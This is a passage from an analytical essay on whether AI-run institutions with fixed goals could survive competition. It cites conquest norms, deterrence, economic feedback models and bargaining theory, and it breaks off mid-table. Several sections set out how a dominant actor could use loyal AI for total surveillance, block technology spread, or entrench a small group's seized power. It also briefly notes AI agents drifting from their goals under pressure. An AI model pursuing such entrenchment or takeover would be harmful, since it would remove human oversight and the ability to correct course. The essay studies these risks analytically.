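Fazal credits much of the fall to a norm against taking territory by force. The United States helped write it into the United Nations Charter and had the power to enforce it. Some governments follow the norm because they want no territory, and others because they fear punishment or see that land disputes cause wars. She also attributes the decline of conquest to nuclear weapons, which made great-power war more frightening, and to trade, which gave countries access to resources they might once have seized.

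The evidence does not isolate the norm's effect so clearly. A review published by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a book in which the political scientist Douglas Lemke compares recognised states with "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory but are not recognised by other states. Since 1945 the norm of sovereignty appears to have lowered death rates more for the contenders than for the states. This is odd if the norm works by protecting recognised states, though according to the review the findings are closer to a rule-based view of world politics than to one based on power alone.

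A secure border greatly helps a badly run state. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend themselves. Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on extracting wealth from Zaire partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. The religious state could likewise enforce its creed with money it would otherwise have had to spend on its army.

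But the norm protects borders better than it protects governments. When Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded and installed a friendlier regime without claiming any land. Vietnam put a puppet government in Cambodia and took no territory beyond some disputed islands. Either event would amount to the end of a locked-in institution, since its aim is to preserve its rule and its goals. Counts of state death therefore understate the danger to such an institution.

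How well the norm against conquest protects an AI-run state also depends heavily on whether other governments accept it as an ordinary state. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Britain signed treaties with Indian states but never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal notes that this slight often preceded invasion. Governments today might treat a country run by AI systems against its people's wishes as occupied territory to be liberated. A country whose citizens had chosen AI rule and still supported it would probably get more protection.

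The norm against conquest has weakened since Fazal warned in her 2007 book that it depended on American power and preferences. In a 2022 article, written weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she argued that the norm's future depended on how far Russia went and how firmly others responded. Russia failed to take Kyiv that spring, but in September it claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to the presidency, declined to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal. Continuation of the low rate since 1945 is therefore not a safe assumption for plans that span decades.

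AI could also make conquest more profitable. Occupiers have often struggled because they needed the cooperation of people who hated them. An occupier with AI workers could run captured mines, power stations and factories itself, and use AI police against resistance. Small states have been protected partly because other states could get resources through trade and because occupied people resisted, and both protections would weaken.

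### Four regimes under pressure

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of removal. Its rulers' goals required taking other people's land, which united enemies who had far more factories and soldiers. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, occupied the whole country and banned the ruling party. Two new German states were founded in 1949, but neither restored the Nazi regime. A locked-in state with expansionist goals would run the same risk, and it would be less able than a human government to give up those goals when the war turned against it. The religious state wants only its own territory, so others have less reason to unite against it.

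Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had governed since the early seventeenth century, is the standard example of conversion. Isolation and the suppression of guns did the country little harm for about two centuries because no strong rival came near. After the American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, but domains in the south-west overthrew it within 15 years. The new rulers abolished the domains and the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class.

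The shoguns changed their methods but still lost power, because lords and warriors inside the system turned against them. The foreign threat brought the shoguns down through people who could change sides. A state with AI staff might have rearmed just as fast and defeated the rebellion. Selection can also come in bursts. Pressure on the shoguns was negligible for two centuries and then became overwhelming within a few years, so an average yearly risk is of little use for judging a state sheltered by distance or terrain.

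The Soviet Union fell behind richer rivals and then ended from within. Its leaders loosened censorship and allowed contested elections. In August 1991, hardliners attempted a coup to hold the union together, but the coup collapsed after troops failed to move against the Russian parliament. The heads of the republics, including Russia's, chose to leave, and the union dissolved that December. No foreign army had invaded it, and it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

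An AI staff would have removed several links in this chain. AI soldiers committed to the founding goals would have carried out the coup's orders, and AI administrators in the republics would not have wanted to secede. The economy would still have been weak, so whether the Soviet Union would have lasted longer depends on whether that weakness alone could have brought it down. North Korea has survived with a weak economy, which suggests that economic weakness alone need not bring down a state.

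North Korea has survived despite falling far behind South Korea economically. By most estimates, the South's income per head is now more than twenty times the North's, although the two were similar around 1970. A ratio of 20 built up over 55 years implies a growth gap of about 5.4 percentage points a year. Yet the same family has ruled the North since 1948, through the loss of its Soviet sponsor and a famine in the 1990s. Nuclear weapons can't explain most of this survival, because the North first tested one in 2006. Chinese support, artillery within range of Seoul and strict control of information all helped earlier. So did the North's position as a buffer state, although many buffer states were eliminated before 1945.

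North Korea's regime has stayed in power while changing its stated goals, so its survival is not evidence that fixed goals endure. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un formally gave up the aim of peaceful reunification with the South, which his grandfather and father had both professed. A locked-in state would be less able to make such a change. If its founders had made reunification a final goal, its AI staff would have had to keep working towards it, even if that endangered the regime.

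### Whether richer neighbours could demoralise an AI staff

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) attributes the Soviet collapse to party members losing faith in their system because they could see that people in non-totalitarian societies were richer and happier. On this account, rivals can weaken a regime merely by existing, without using military force. North Korea's survival is consistent with this, since its rulers have gone to great lengths to prevent the comparison.

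Whether the comparison would affect AI officials depends on the final goal the founders gave them. Communism promised prosperity, so a richer West was evidence against it. If the founders had told AI officials to make the people prosperous and had recommended central planning only as the means, competent officials would see that the neighbours were richer and drop central planning, and the state would remain value-stable. Officials whose final goal was central planning itself would keep it, even after seeing from the same evidence that it made people poorer.

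The religious state's staff are of the second kind. A neighbour's wealth is irrelevant to whether a religion should stay in force, except as a warning that the neighbour can afford a larger army. This assumes that the staff hold their goals as firmly as the founders intended, but some of Arike and colleagues' trading agents drifted from their goals under pressure much like that Caplan describes.

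Comparison with richer neighbours could still influence humans. If the founders or their heirs kept the right to amend the goals, it might persuade them to do so. Ordinary believers could lose their faith or leave. AI workers could replace their labour, but a religion is hardly in force without believers, so to preserve it the state would have to stop them from leaving and block unwelcome news.

### Deterrence, attack and defence

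A small state can survive beside much larger ones if attacking it costs more than it is worth. That cost depends on the balance between attack and defence. Let *k* be the number of dollars an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. If *k* is 10 and both sides spend the same share of their output on the contest, the defender can hold out against a rival up to ten times its size.

Combined with the share formula, this gives a rough survival time. Suppose the religious state is a tenth the size of its strongest rival and grows three percentage points a year more slowly. If *k* is 100, it can hold out for about 77 years, until the rival is a hundred times its size. If *k* is 1,000, it can hold out for about 154 years. Each tenfold increase in *k* adds about 77 years, so even a very large defensive advantage only postpones the danger while the growth gap lasts.

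Heavier military spending may not help, because it takes money from other uses. If the state raises its defence budget from 2% to 10% of output by cutting investment, its defences become five times as strong. But in the reinvestment model, with 0.3 units of output per unit of capital, its growth falls by another 2.4 percentage points a year. With *k* at 100, it would survive for only about 72 years. Investing for 77 years and then rearming would extend its survival to about 107 years, provided that its rival did not attack immediately on noticing the rearmament.

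Nuclear weapons make a state's survival largely independent of its size. A state that could not defeat an invasion can still deter one by convincing its rival that a few warheads would reach the rival's cities. Suppose it has 200 warheads, a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them, and missile defences would stop 80% of the rest. Four would get through, far more than most governments would accept. The rival's economy could be ten or a thousand times larger without changing this calculation, as long as the percentages stayed the same.

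The historical record is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest than people often assume. Nobody has conquered a nuclear-armed state, but the nine countries with such weapons have had them for only about 500 years combined. If violent state death had continued at its pre-1945 rate of 0.22% a year, the chance of seeing no case in 500 years would still be about one in three. Most of the nine are also large or have strong allies, and would probably have been safe without nuclear weapons. The argument for deterrence rests mainly on the enormous destruction a nuclear strike would cause.

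A larger and faster-growing rival could use AI to change the percentages. Better analysis of satellite and sonar data might reveal mobile launchers and submarines, and better guidance might improve missile defence. If a surprise attack destroyed 99% of the 200 warheads and defences stopped 95% of the rest, the chance of any getting through would be about one in ten. The state would need 8,000 warheads to again expect four to get through. Its share of world output would then matter again, because building, hiding and guarding 8,000 warheads is expensive.

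Cyberattacks on command systems are another danger. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that when AI becomes cheaper and easier to get, attackers and defenders both have a reason to use far more of it. They expect much ordinary cognitive work to become a cheap commodity, except in adversarial situations, which may require the best models available. The religious state might safely run its schools and tax offices with old AI, but it could be destroyed if it relied on old AI to guard its missiles.

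Running on AI would make some of a state's threats more credible. AI systems built to retaliate would launch a strike even when it could no longer save anyone, which human officers might refuse to do. AI staff could also endure the aftermath better than people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a well-prepared AI civilisation could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive years of darkened skies after an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption, and the same should apply to soot from burning cities. The believers would fare much worse, though, and a state that existed to keep their religion in force would have to take that into account.

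Fixed goals could also make the state easier to manipulate. A rival that knew exactly what the state was committed to defending could gradually take everything just short of it. If spies stole a copy of the AI system that decides on retaliation, they could run it through thousands of simulated crises and learn which provocations would not trigger a response. An adaptive government can change its leaders and its red lines after such a leak. The religious state could change its methods, and it should retrain or replace the stolen system, but the new system would still have to serve the same goals.

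### The religious state's prospects

With a working nuclear deterrent, the religious state would probably end up somewhat like North Korea, much poorer than its neighbours and too dangerous to invade. Its AI staff would protect it from the kind of defection that ended the Soviet Union. A rival could still use embargoes to slow the state down, since few governments would risk nuclear war because another country refused to sell them chips. If the state could not make its own chips, its AI would fall behind and its weapons would gradually become vulnerable. An embargo would be much less effective if several competing powers were willing to supply the state.

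The state's chance of lasting depends heavily on which historical rate applies. At the post-1945 rate of 0.04% a year, it would have about a 65% chance of surviving violent removal for a thousand years and about a 1% chance for ten thousand. At the earlier rate of 0.22%, the thousand-year chance would be about 11%. Lasting a million years would require the risk to keep falling, and a state that its rivals are outgrowing has no obvious way to keep lowering it.

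These periods might also be much shorter in calendar time. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that social processes and technical progress cause most wars and major shifts in power, and that AI able to think much faster than people would speed up both. Construction, mining and troop movements would speed up less. But if the events that endanger states came ten times as often, the state would have about a 65% chance of lasting a century, even starting from the low post-1945 risk.

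## Finding how large a lead would end the competition

The religious state can deter its richer neighbours, but it can't stop them from growing. An institution far enough ahead of everyone else could stop any other power from growing into a rival again, so its own slow growth would no longer endanger it. An institution might be this far ahead from the start, or it might begin with a modest lead that keeps growing by itself.

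### What share of power makes an institution safe

Because loyal AI systems would do all of a dominant institution's essential work, outsiders could not bring it down by striking or refusing to cooperate. They would have to do something harmful, and the institution would have the resources to watch them. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a serious attempt to overthrow the institution would probably take many steps, each of which might expose the plotters. Each time a mistake came to light, the institution could make similar ones less likely.

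Watching everyone would have been far too expensive at 2022 prices. At $10 an hour for each watcher, monitoring eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After one decade, the cost would be about equal to world output at the slow end of that range and about 2% of it at the fast end. Watching only potential threats would cost much less.

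The argument also requires that the institution want to stay dominant, at least as a means to its other goals, and a state that cares only about its own territory might not. Its AI must also be capable enough to recognise threats, and a loyal system may miss a plot by a much more capable one. The institution therefore has to stay at the cutting edge or ban all better AI, and it could enforce a ban only if it controlled every place where someone might build such a system. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

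They do not say what share of world power counts as dominance. Being stronger than all others combined implies having more than half, and their claim about millions of years assumes the backing of a large majority. The earlier ratio *k*, the number of dollars needed to overcome each dollar of defence, gives a rough threshold. If everyone devotes the same share of output to the contest, an institution can subdue the rest of the world once its output is more than *k* times everyone else's combined.

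| Attack dollars needed per dollar of defence (*k*) | Share of world output needed to subdue everyone else | Share needed to hold out against everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

When defence is easier, dominance is harder to achieve and an institution has less need of it. If *k* is 10, an institution with a tenth of world output could withstand all the others together, but it would need about nine-tenths to end the competition. Nuclear weapons raise the requirement further, because a dominant institution would also need a way to disarm its rivals or shoot down their missiles.

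An institution also doesn't have to be locked in when it wins. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant actor might at first secure only enough stability to last a few decades, then use that time to learn how to make its AI systems more reliable and to decide what to lock in. A government could therefore remain completely free to change its goals while it competed, then lock them in after it had won. Competition that puts institutions with fixed goals at a disadvantage would not prevent this kind of lock-in.

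### When a lead feeds on itself

Few institutions are likely to begin with three-quarters of the world's output. A smaller lead might still end the competition if it grew by itself. Christiano argues that shares stay constant when everyone reinvests equally, but this assumes that everyone earns the same return. A leader in AI might earn a higher return because it is ahead.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how large a lead would end the competition. The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any work a person can. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically. Such a lead need not be permanent or allow the leader to coerce anyone.

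The model follows the gap between the blocs in technology (how productive their AI is), deployment (how much of their work AI does) and hardware (the chips, data centres and power available to run it). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10% ahead, a gap of 0.7 that it has about twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

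0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap).

If investment responds quickly, the capital gap soon matches the sum of the other two, and so does the income gap. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

The leader begins with a head start lasting 3 to 24 months. Once this fades, and while there is enough hardware, two equations govern the lead:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

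yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The coefficient λx is normally negative, because the follower copies the leader's technology. At −0.14, copying alone would halve the technology gap in about five years. Similarly, λz is negative because the follower catches up in using AI. The other two coefficients favour the leader. β is the rate at which wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and ρ is the rate at which better AI leads to wider use.

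Suppose both λs are negative. The technology gap widens if the deployment gap is large enough, specifically if it is more than |λx|/β times the technology gap. The deployment gap widens if it is less than ρ/|λz| times the technology gap. Both can widen together only if the first of these limits is lower than the second, which is the same as saying that

βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of the feedback loop between using AI and improving it, and the right side is the strength of copying and catching up.

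For example, suppose both gaps would shrink by 20% a year without the loop, so that λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the lead shrinks by 10% a year. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead grows by 10% a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratio between the blocs squares each time the gap doubles, which takes about seven years. A leader that is 1.3 times as rich as the follower becomes 1.7 times as rich after seven years, 2.9 times after 14 and 8 times after 21. The growth gap widens as the lead does, whereas it stayed the same from year to year in the earlier share formula.

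Shortages of hardware can slow the leader down, since it can't use more AI than it has the machines to run. They can also protect its lead. When hardware is the limit, the leader can turn its higher income into more hardware, which lets it use more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. Sytsma's condition for this loop to feed on itself is

βμ > λx(λh + μ),

where μ is the rate at which an income gap widens the hardware gap, and λh is negative because the follower builds hardware too. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 0.3, μ has to exceed 0.08. In Sytsma's calibration, that roughly corresponds to putting an extra 8% of output a year into AI infrastructure, which is close to wartime mobilisation. If β is 0.9, about 3.6% is enough.

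A lead can also grow without either loop if λx is positive, which would mean that better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the lead despite copying.

### What the simulations imply for human-level AI

Nobody knows the values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered eight scenarios, which combined four lengths of head start with fast or slow investment. In each scenario, the lead eventually disappeared in 20% to 24% of the runs. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening but usually still small, with the leader on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years.

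A longer head start produced more 100-fold gaps, but it barely changed how many runs converged. In this model, the size of the initial lead affects how soon a gap becomes extreme, but the feedback coefficients determine whether a lead of any size eventually becomes overwhelming or disappears.

Most of the extreme results came from self-reinforcing AI progress. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative value. The lead always widens in this model when λx is positive, so all the runs that converged must have had a negative value. The approximate split in the table follows from this and the reported totals.

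| Result after 20 years | AI progress feeds on itself (about 2,500 runs) | It does not (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead disappearing | None | 56% |
| Lead widening, but under 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Lead of 100-fold or more | 78% | 5% |

Only 82 runs reached a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing progress. The loop through income and hardware caused 80 of these gaps. The loop between using AI and improving it caused only two, mainly because a leader that expands its use of AI quickly tends to run short of hardware and then depends on the first loop.

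The right-hand column fits better than the overall results if AI stays at about human level. Even without superintelligence, a very large number of human-level AI researchers might be enough to start self-reinforcing progress. But if that progress continued for long, AI would probably not stay at human level. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can rule out that progress will keep accelerating after human-level AI, but add that limits in natural systems usually slow this kind of growth long before it runs away.

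The percentages come from drawing every value in a range equally often, and the ranges are partly guesses, so the percentages are not probabilities. If λx had ranged from −0.30 to 0.10, three-quarters of the runs would have had a negative λx, and far fewer would have reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma reached the upper limit of 0.50 for λx by assuming that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. The ranges for β and ρ, from 0 to 1, have no historical precedent.

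Even a 100-fold gap in income per person might not amount to dominance, because its effect on total output depends on population. A bloc with 4% of the world's people and 100 times everyone else's income would have about 81% of world output. By the earlier reasoning, it could subdue the others only if attackers needed to spend no more than about four dollars for each dollar of defence. Sytsma also assumes that the rate of catching up stays the same however large the gap becomes. If the follower learned faster the further behind it fell, the gap would level off at some very large size.

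### What fixed goals would do to a lead

Sytsma's model leaves out the blocs' goals. They differ only in the leader's head start, and both can rely on their AI to do what they intend. A simplified version of the model shows what happens if the leader's goals also slow it down.

Suppose a single gap *g* changes by *rg* a year because of feedback, and the leader loses *c* a year by spending on its goals and checking its AI systems. The gap then changes by *rg* − *c* each year, so if *r* is positive, the lead grows only when *g* is greater than *c*/*r*. If *r* is 10% a year and *c* is three percentage points of growth a year, the threshold is 0.3, and a locked-in institution would need to begin about 35% ahead. With a smaller lead, its losses would outweigh the feedback, its rivals would overtake it, and the feedback would then work for them. If *c* were one point, it would need a lead of about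 11%. If *c* were ten points, it would have to be 2.7 times as far along as its rivals.

If *r* is negative, no lead is large enough to end the competition. If *r* is −10% a year and the institution's goals slow its growth by three percentage points, it would lose any lead it had and end up about 26% behind its rivals. It would stay there because its rivals' advances would reach it as fast as its goals held it back. This is the steady gap that copying could produce, as in the earlier discussion of growth gaps.

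Feedback is much more dangerous to an institution that is already behind. With a constant growth gap of three percentage points a year, the religious state's strongest rival took about 77 years to grow from 10 to 100 times the state's size. If the whole difference in size instead fed back into growth at 10% a year, this would take about seven years. This is an extreme case, because part of the difference in size would come from population and might not feed back.

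Rivals might still be able to interrupt the feedback after a locked-in institution pulls ahead. Sytsma tested this by letting the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on how quickly the leader could build up its hardware. Where AI progress did not feed on itself, a medium-strength version kept the gap below 100-fold in 67.5% of the cases that would otherwise have reached it, and a strong version did so in 92.8%, though there were only about 80 such cases. Where progress did feed on itself, the strong version succeeded in only 11.5% of cases and delayed the 100-fold gap by a little over a year on average in the rest. Its success rate rose to about a quarter if the follower began early. Policies that only limited the leader's access to foreign markets were much less effective in both settings.

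These results suggest that rivals can check a leader whose advantage comes from money and machines even after it is well ahead, but that they have much less time to do so if the advantage comes from AI that improves itself.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A second, simpler model implies a similar danger. Tom Davidson presents the argument as speculative in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, a larger economy does not grow faster just because it is larger. After human-level AI, a country could use its output to build computers and robots, which would serve as additional workers and produce more output. More workers would also make more discoveries, so growth might speed up as the economy grew. Most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

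In the simplest case, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and grows at 2%. After 25 years, the country has quadrupled its output and the others have doubled theirs, so its share is 75%. After 33 years, its output has grown 100-fold and theirs about threefold, so its share is 98%. Most of the change comes in the last few years, when growth is far faster than any large economy has achieved. If physical limits stopped the acceleration after 25 years, the country would have three-quarters of world output and no reason to expect a larger share.

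Trade among the other countries increases the lead a country needs. If they trade freely with one another, they grow as one large economy, so a country must start with more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would bring the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

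No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on firms in many countries. Cutting off trade might temporarily shrink everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that loss, or separate from the others gradually, since a short delay matters little if the economy will soon double every year.

Copying is a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to discover new technology while others can buy it, steal it, or reverse-engineer it. The leader's own companies would want to sell it abroad, and much of the value of AI would come from combining it with factories and workers in other countries. For example, American AI might direct German workers in German factories, and the robots they built would be in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that made its own economy richer. Forethought concludes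 that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent its technology from spreading.

A locked-in state might be unusually good at blocking these sales. Its AI officials would not take bribes or lobby for exporters, and they would enforce the same policy for decades. Forethought itself suggests that a small group that seized power could use obedient AI systems this way. Whether a locked-in state would do so depends on its goals. The medical-device firm could not hoard its technology, because its goals require it to supply poor countries at cost, and each machine it supplied would give competitors something to copy.

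Members of a coalition that could outgrow everyone else may also worry that some of them would later outgrow the other members. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of world output could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the coalition. A single state does not face this problem because its government can stop regions from breaking away. AI systems that were certain to keep a promise might solve it for a coalition.

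Even an enormous lead might be temporary if it came only from technology, because the others would catch up once nothing remained to discover. Forethought suggests that space could make the lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, and would keep that share after the others caught up technologically. A country's share of the energy might also be much larger than its share of output, but only if whoever reached space first could keep others out, which is uncertain.

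A single company is less likely than a country to outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which Forethought puts at about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it could pass $400 trillion in nine months only if its factories and machines doubled every month. Forethought's estimate for physical capital soon after human-level AI is closer to one doubling a year. At that rate, the company would need about nine years, and it would have to keep its monopoly and fend off its government throughout. Davidson later judged a takeoff by one company more plausible if AI had first improved itself far beyond human level, which is outside the human-level case.

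The unlikely scenario that Carvalho describes, in which AI companies absorb much of the economy, also needs no more than human-level AI.

### How quickly leads in AI have disappeared

Both models depend heavily on how fast technology spreads, and the AI industry offers some evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that no AI model since has come close to that. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median AI model has kept it for about seven weeks.

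This is a strong sign that a firm's lead in AI is hard to keep, but much weaker evidence that a state's lead is. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, so the lead was passing between American developers. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a more direct measure of how fast capabilities reach everyone else. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they were three months behind the best closed models on average, and it puts the lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter most to a state that has to protect its weapons from rivals.

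These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private tests may overstate it, though, because outside companies sometimes run the open models badly. If the factor is two, a four-month lag would be about eight months.

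If better AI doubled productivity every year, a four-month lead would make the leader about 26% more productive and a seven-month lead about 50%. In the simplified model with 10% feedback, a locked-in institution whose goals set it back three points a year needed to be 35% ahead. An American institution's average lead over China, seven months, would exceed that threshold, but its four-month lead over the makers of open models would not. The threshold only matters if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, and an average lag doesn't show whether it does. A lag that kept lengthening would be better evidence. The estimated lag for open models rose from three to four months, but this is weak evidence because the rise is small and the two estimates cover such different periods.

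Cheap copying also works against an institution that freezes its AI. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and about $1,000 in ten. An institution could not stay ahead for long with any fixed level of AI, but if it fell behind, it could catch up to recent capabilities cheaply, provided someone was willing to sell or publish them.

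That last condition may not hold. Companies have so far released much of what others copied. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a chart of how performance rose with computing power, made similar models much easier to build. A locked-in state that wanted to stay ahead would not publish such information. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's post, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, adds that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a leader whose AI was improving much faster could pull away before its secrets got out. The commenter also thinks even a small nation could do this with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. But if AI were at about human level, rivals would have their own AI spies and engineers, and copying would speed up along with discovery.

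## Checking whether rivals could end the competition by agreement

Even if copying stops any one institution from pulling far ahead, rivals could still agree to stop competing. A locked-in state protected by a reliable treaty would not need to dominate the others or grow quickly. A cartel, in which firms agree not to undercut one another, could similarly protect the medical-device firm. Either way, a slow-growing institution could keep its goals indefinitely in a world that still had several powers.

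Whether an agreement would end the competition depends on what it limits. If the religious state's neighbours promised only to respect its borders, they would keep outgrowing it, and every decade they would have less to lose by breaking the promise. A treaty that also capped data centres or weapons research would shrink the growth gap, but compliance would be much harder to check.

### Orwell's three superstates

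In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), three powers together keep the world locked in. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are about equally strong, and their natural defences are so good that two of them together could not conquer the third. They are always at war, but only over border regions, and none takes a step that risks serious defeat. After a war in which hundreds of atomic bombs fell, all three stopped using them, though they made no formal agreement to do so.

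A book within the novel argues that war used to keep rulers realistic, because a state that deceived itself about guns and aeroplanes would lose to one that didn't. Once nobody can conquer them, rulers can impose any doctrine they like. The novel's rulers also forbid contact with foreigners, which prevents the comparison that Caplan blamed for the Soviet collapse.

Each of three equal powers is safe from the other two combined only if an attacker has to spend more than two dollars to overcome each dollar of defence. If it took ten dollars, and one power grew a percentage point a year more slowly than the other two, those two would together be ten times its size, and able to overcome it, after about 160 years. Orwell's powers avoid this because all three have let science and industry stagnate, so the balance between them depends on that stagnation as well as on nobody attacking.

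AI-run states would also lack one of the motives that restrain Orwell's rulers. Those rulers want the war to continue because it keeps everyone afraid and uses up goods that would make their people comfortable and harder to control. Loyal AI staff do not need an enemy to stay obedient, so AI-run states would have to be restrained by the losses from war or by an agreement that each side could trust.

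Orwell also describes how a power might cheat. Each power plans to surround a rival with bases, sign a pact of friendship, wait years until the rival stops worrying, and then fire atomic rockets from every base at once. He dismisses this as a daydream. Whether such a plan could work for AI-run states depends on how fast a cheat could gain strength and how likely the rival would be to notice.

### Why rivals may be unable to promise peace

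War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so some settlement usually exists that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that one reason rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and a motive to bluff. In 1904, Russia's leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they were almost certain they would win a war. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining its plans would have spoiled them. A state whose AI could locate an enemy's submarines would face the same difficulty.

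The other reason is the commitment problem. Two sides may know of a deal that both prefer to war and still be unable to make it, because one of them would later have a reason to break it and nobody could prevent that. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again does not help, because the victim of a broken promise may not be alive to punish it.

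This applies to locked-in institutions, because Fearon assumes that each side knows the other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. Stable values are therefore not enough to make an institution's promises believable.

A slow-growing institution may be the one that attacks. Suppose the religious state and a faster-growing neighbour both claim a mining province. Holding all of it is worth 1 a year to either state, and each values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's, so holding it for ever is worth 20. The religious state has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance from next year on, and fighting would reduce its total benefit by 3.

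Attacking now is worth 7 to the religious state (half of 20, minus 3). If it waits, fighting next year would be worth only 1 (a fifth of 20, minus 3), so the neighbour would have to offer it no more than that. Even if the neighbour gave up the whole province this year, waiting would be worth only 1.95. The religious state therefore attacks, although splitting the province evenly for ever would be worth 10 to each side, more than either could expect from war. The neighbour cannot credibly promise the even split, because it would be able to demand more next year.

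In this example, the religious state would attack if its losses from the war were less than 9. Its losses in a nuclear war would surely be greater, so deterrence can both protect a declining state from attack and keep it from attacking. Fearon emphasises that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. For the religious state, that peace might include terms that end the religion.

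A large advantage to striking first can also rule out peace. The costs of war can be measured as shares of the value of whatever is in dispute. Peace can then hold without an enforcer only if the two sides' combined costs exceed the difference between a state's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when the other side attacks. If those chances are 80% and 20%, the combined costs must exceed 60% of the value in dispute. Peace would be harder to sustain between two of Shulman's superorganisms, which would give little weight to even enormous losses.

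Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. Even in July 1914, European leaders did not think in these terms, though they believed attacking first was a great advantage. He thinks such advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism is at work in preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk. Power would probably shift more slowly with human-level AI, which would leave more room for peace.

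A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its growth in strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. An AI power could similarly share its chips with a slower rival or cap its data centres. The rival might still distrust any deal that affected future strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

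### When quiet cheating pays

Suppose two locked-in states of equal size agree not to build AI above a certain level. The table gives one state's yearly payoff, depending on what each state does.

| | The other state complies | The other state cheats |
|---|---|---|
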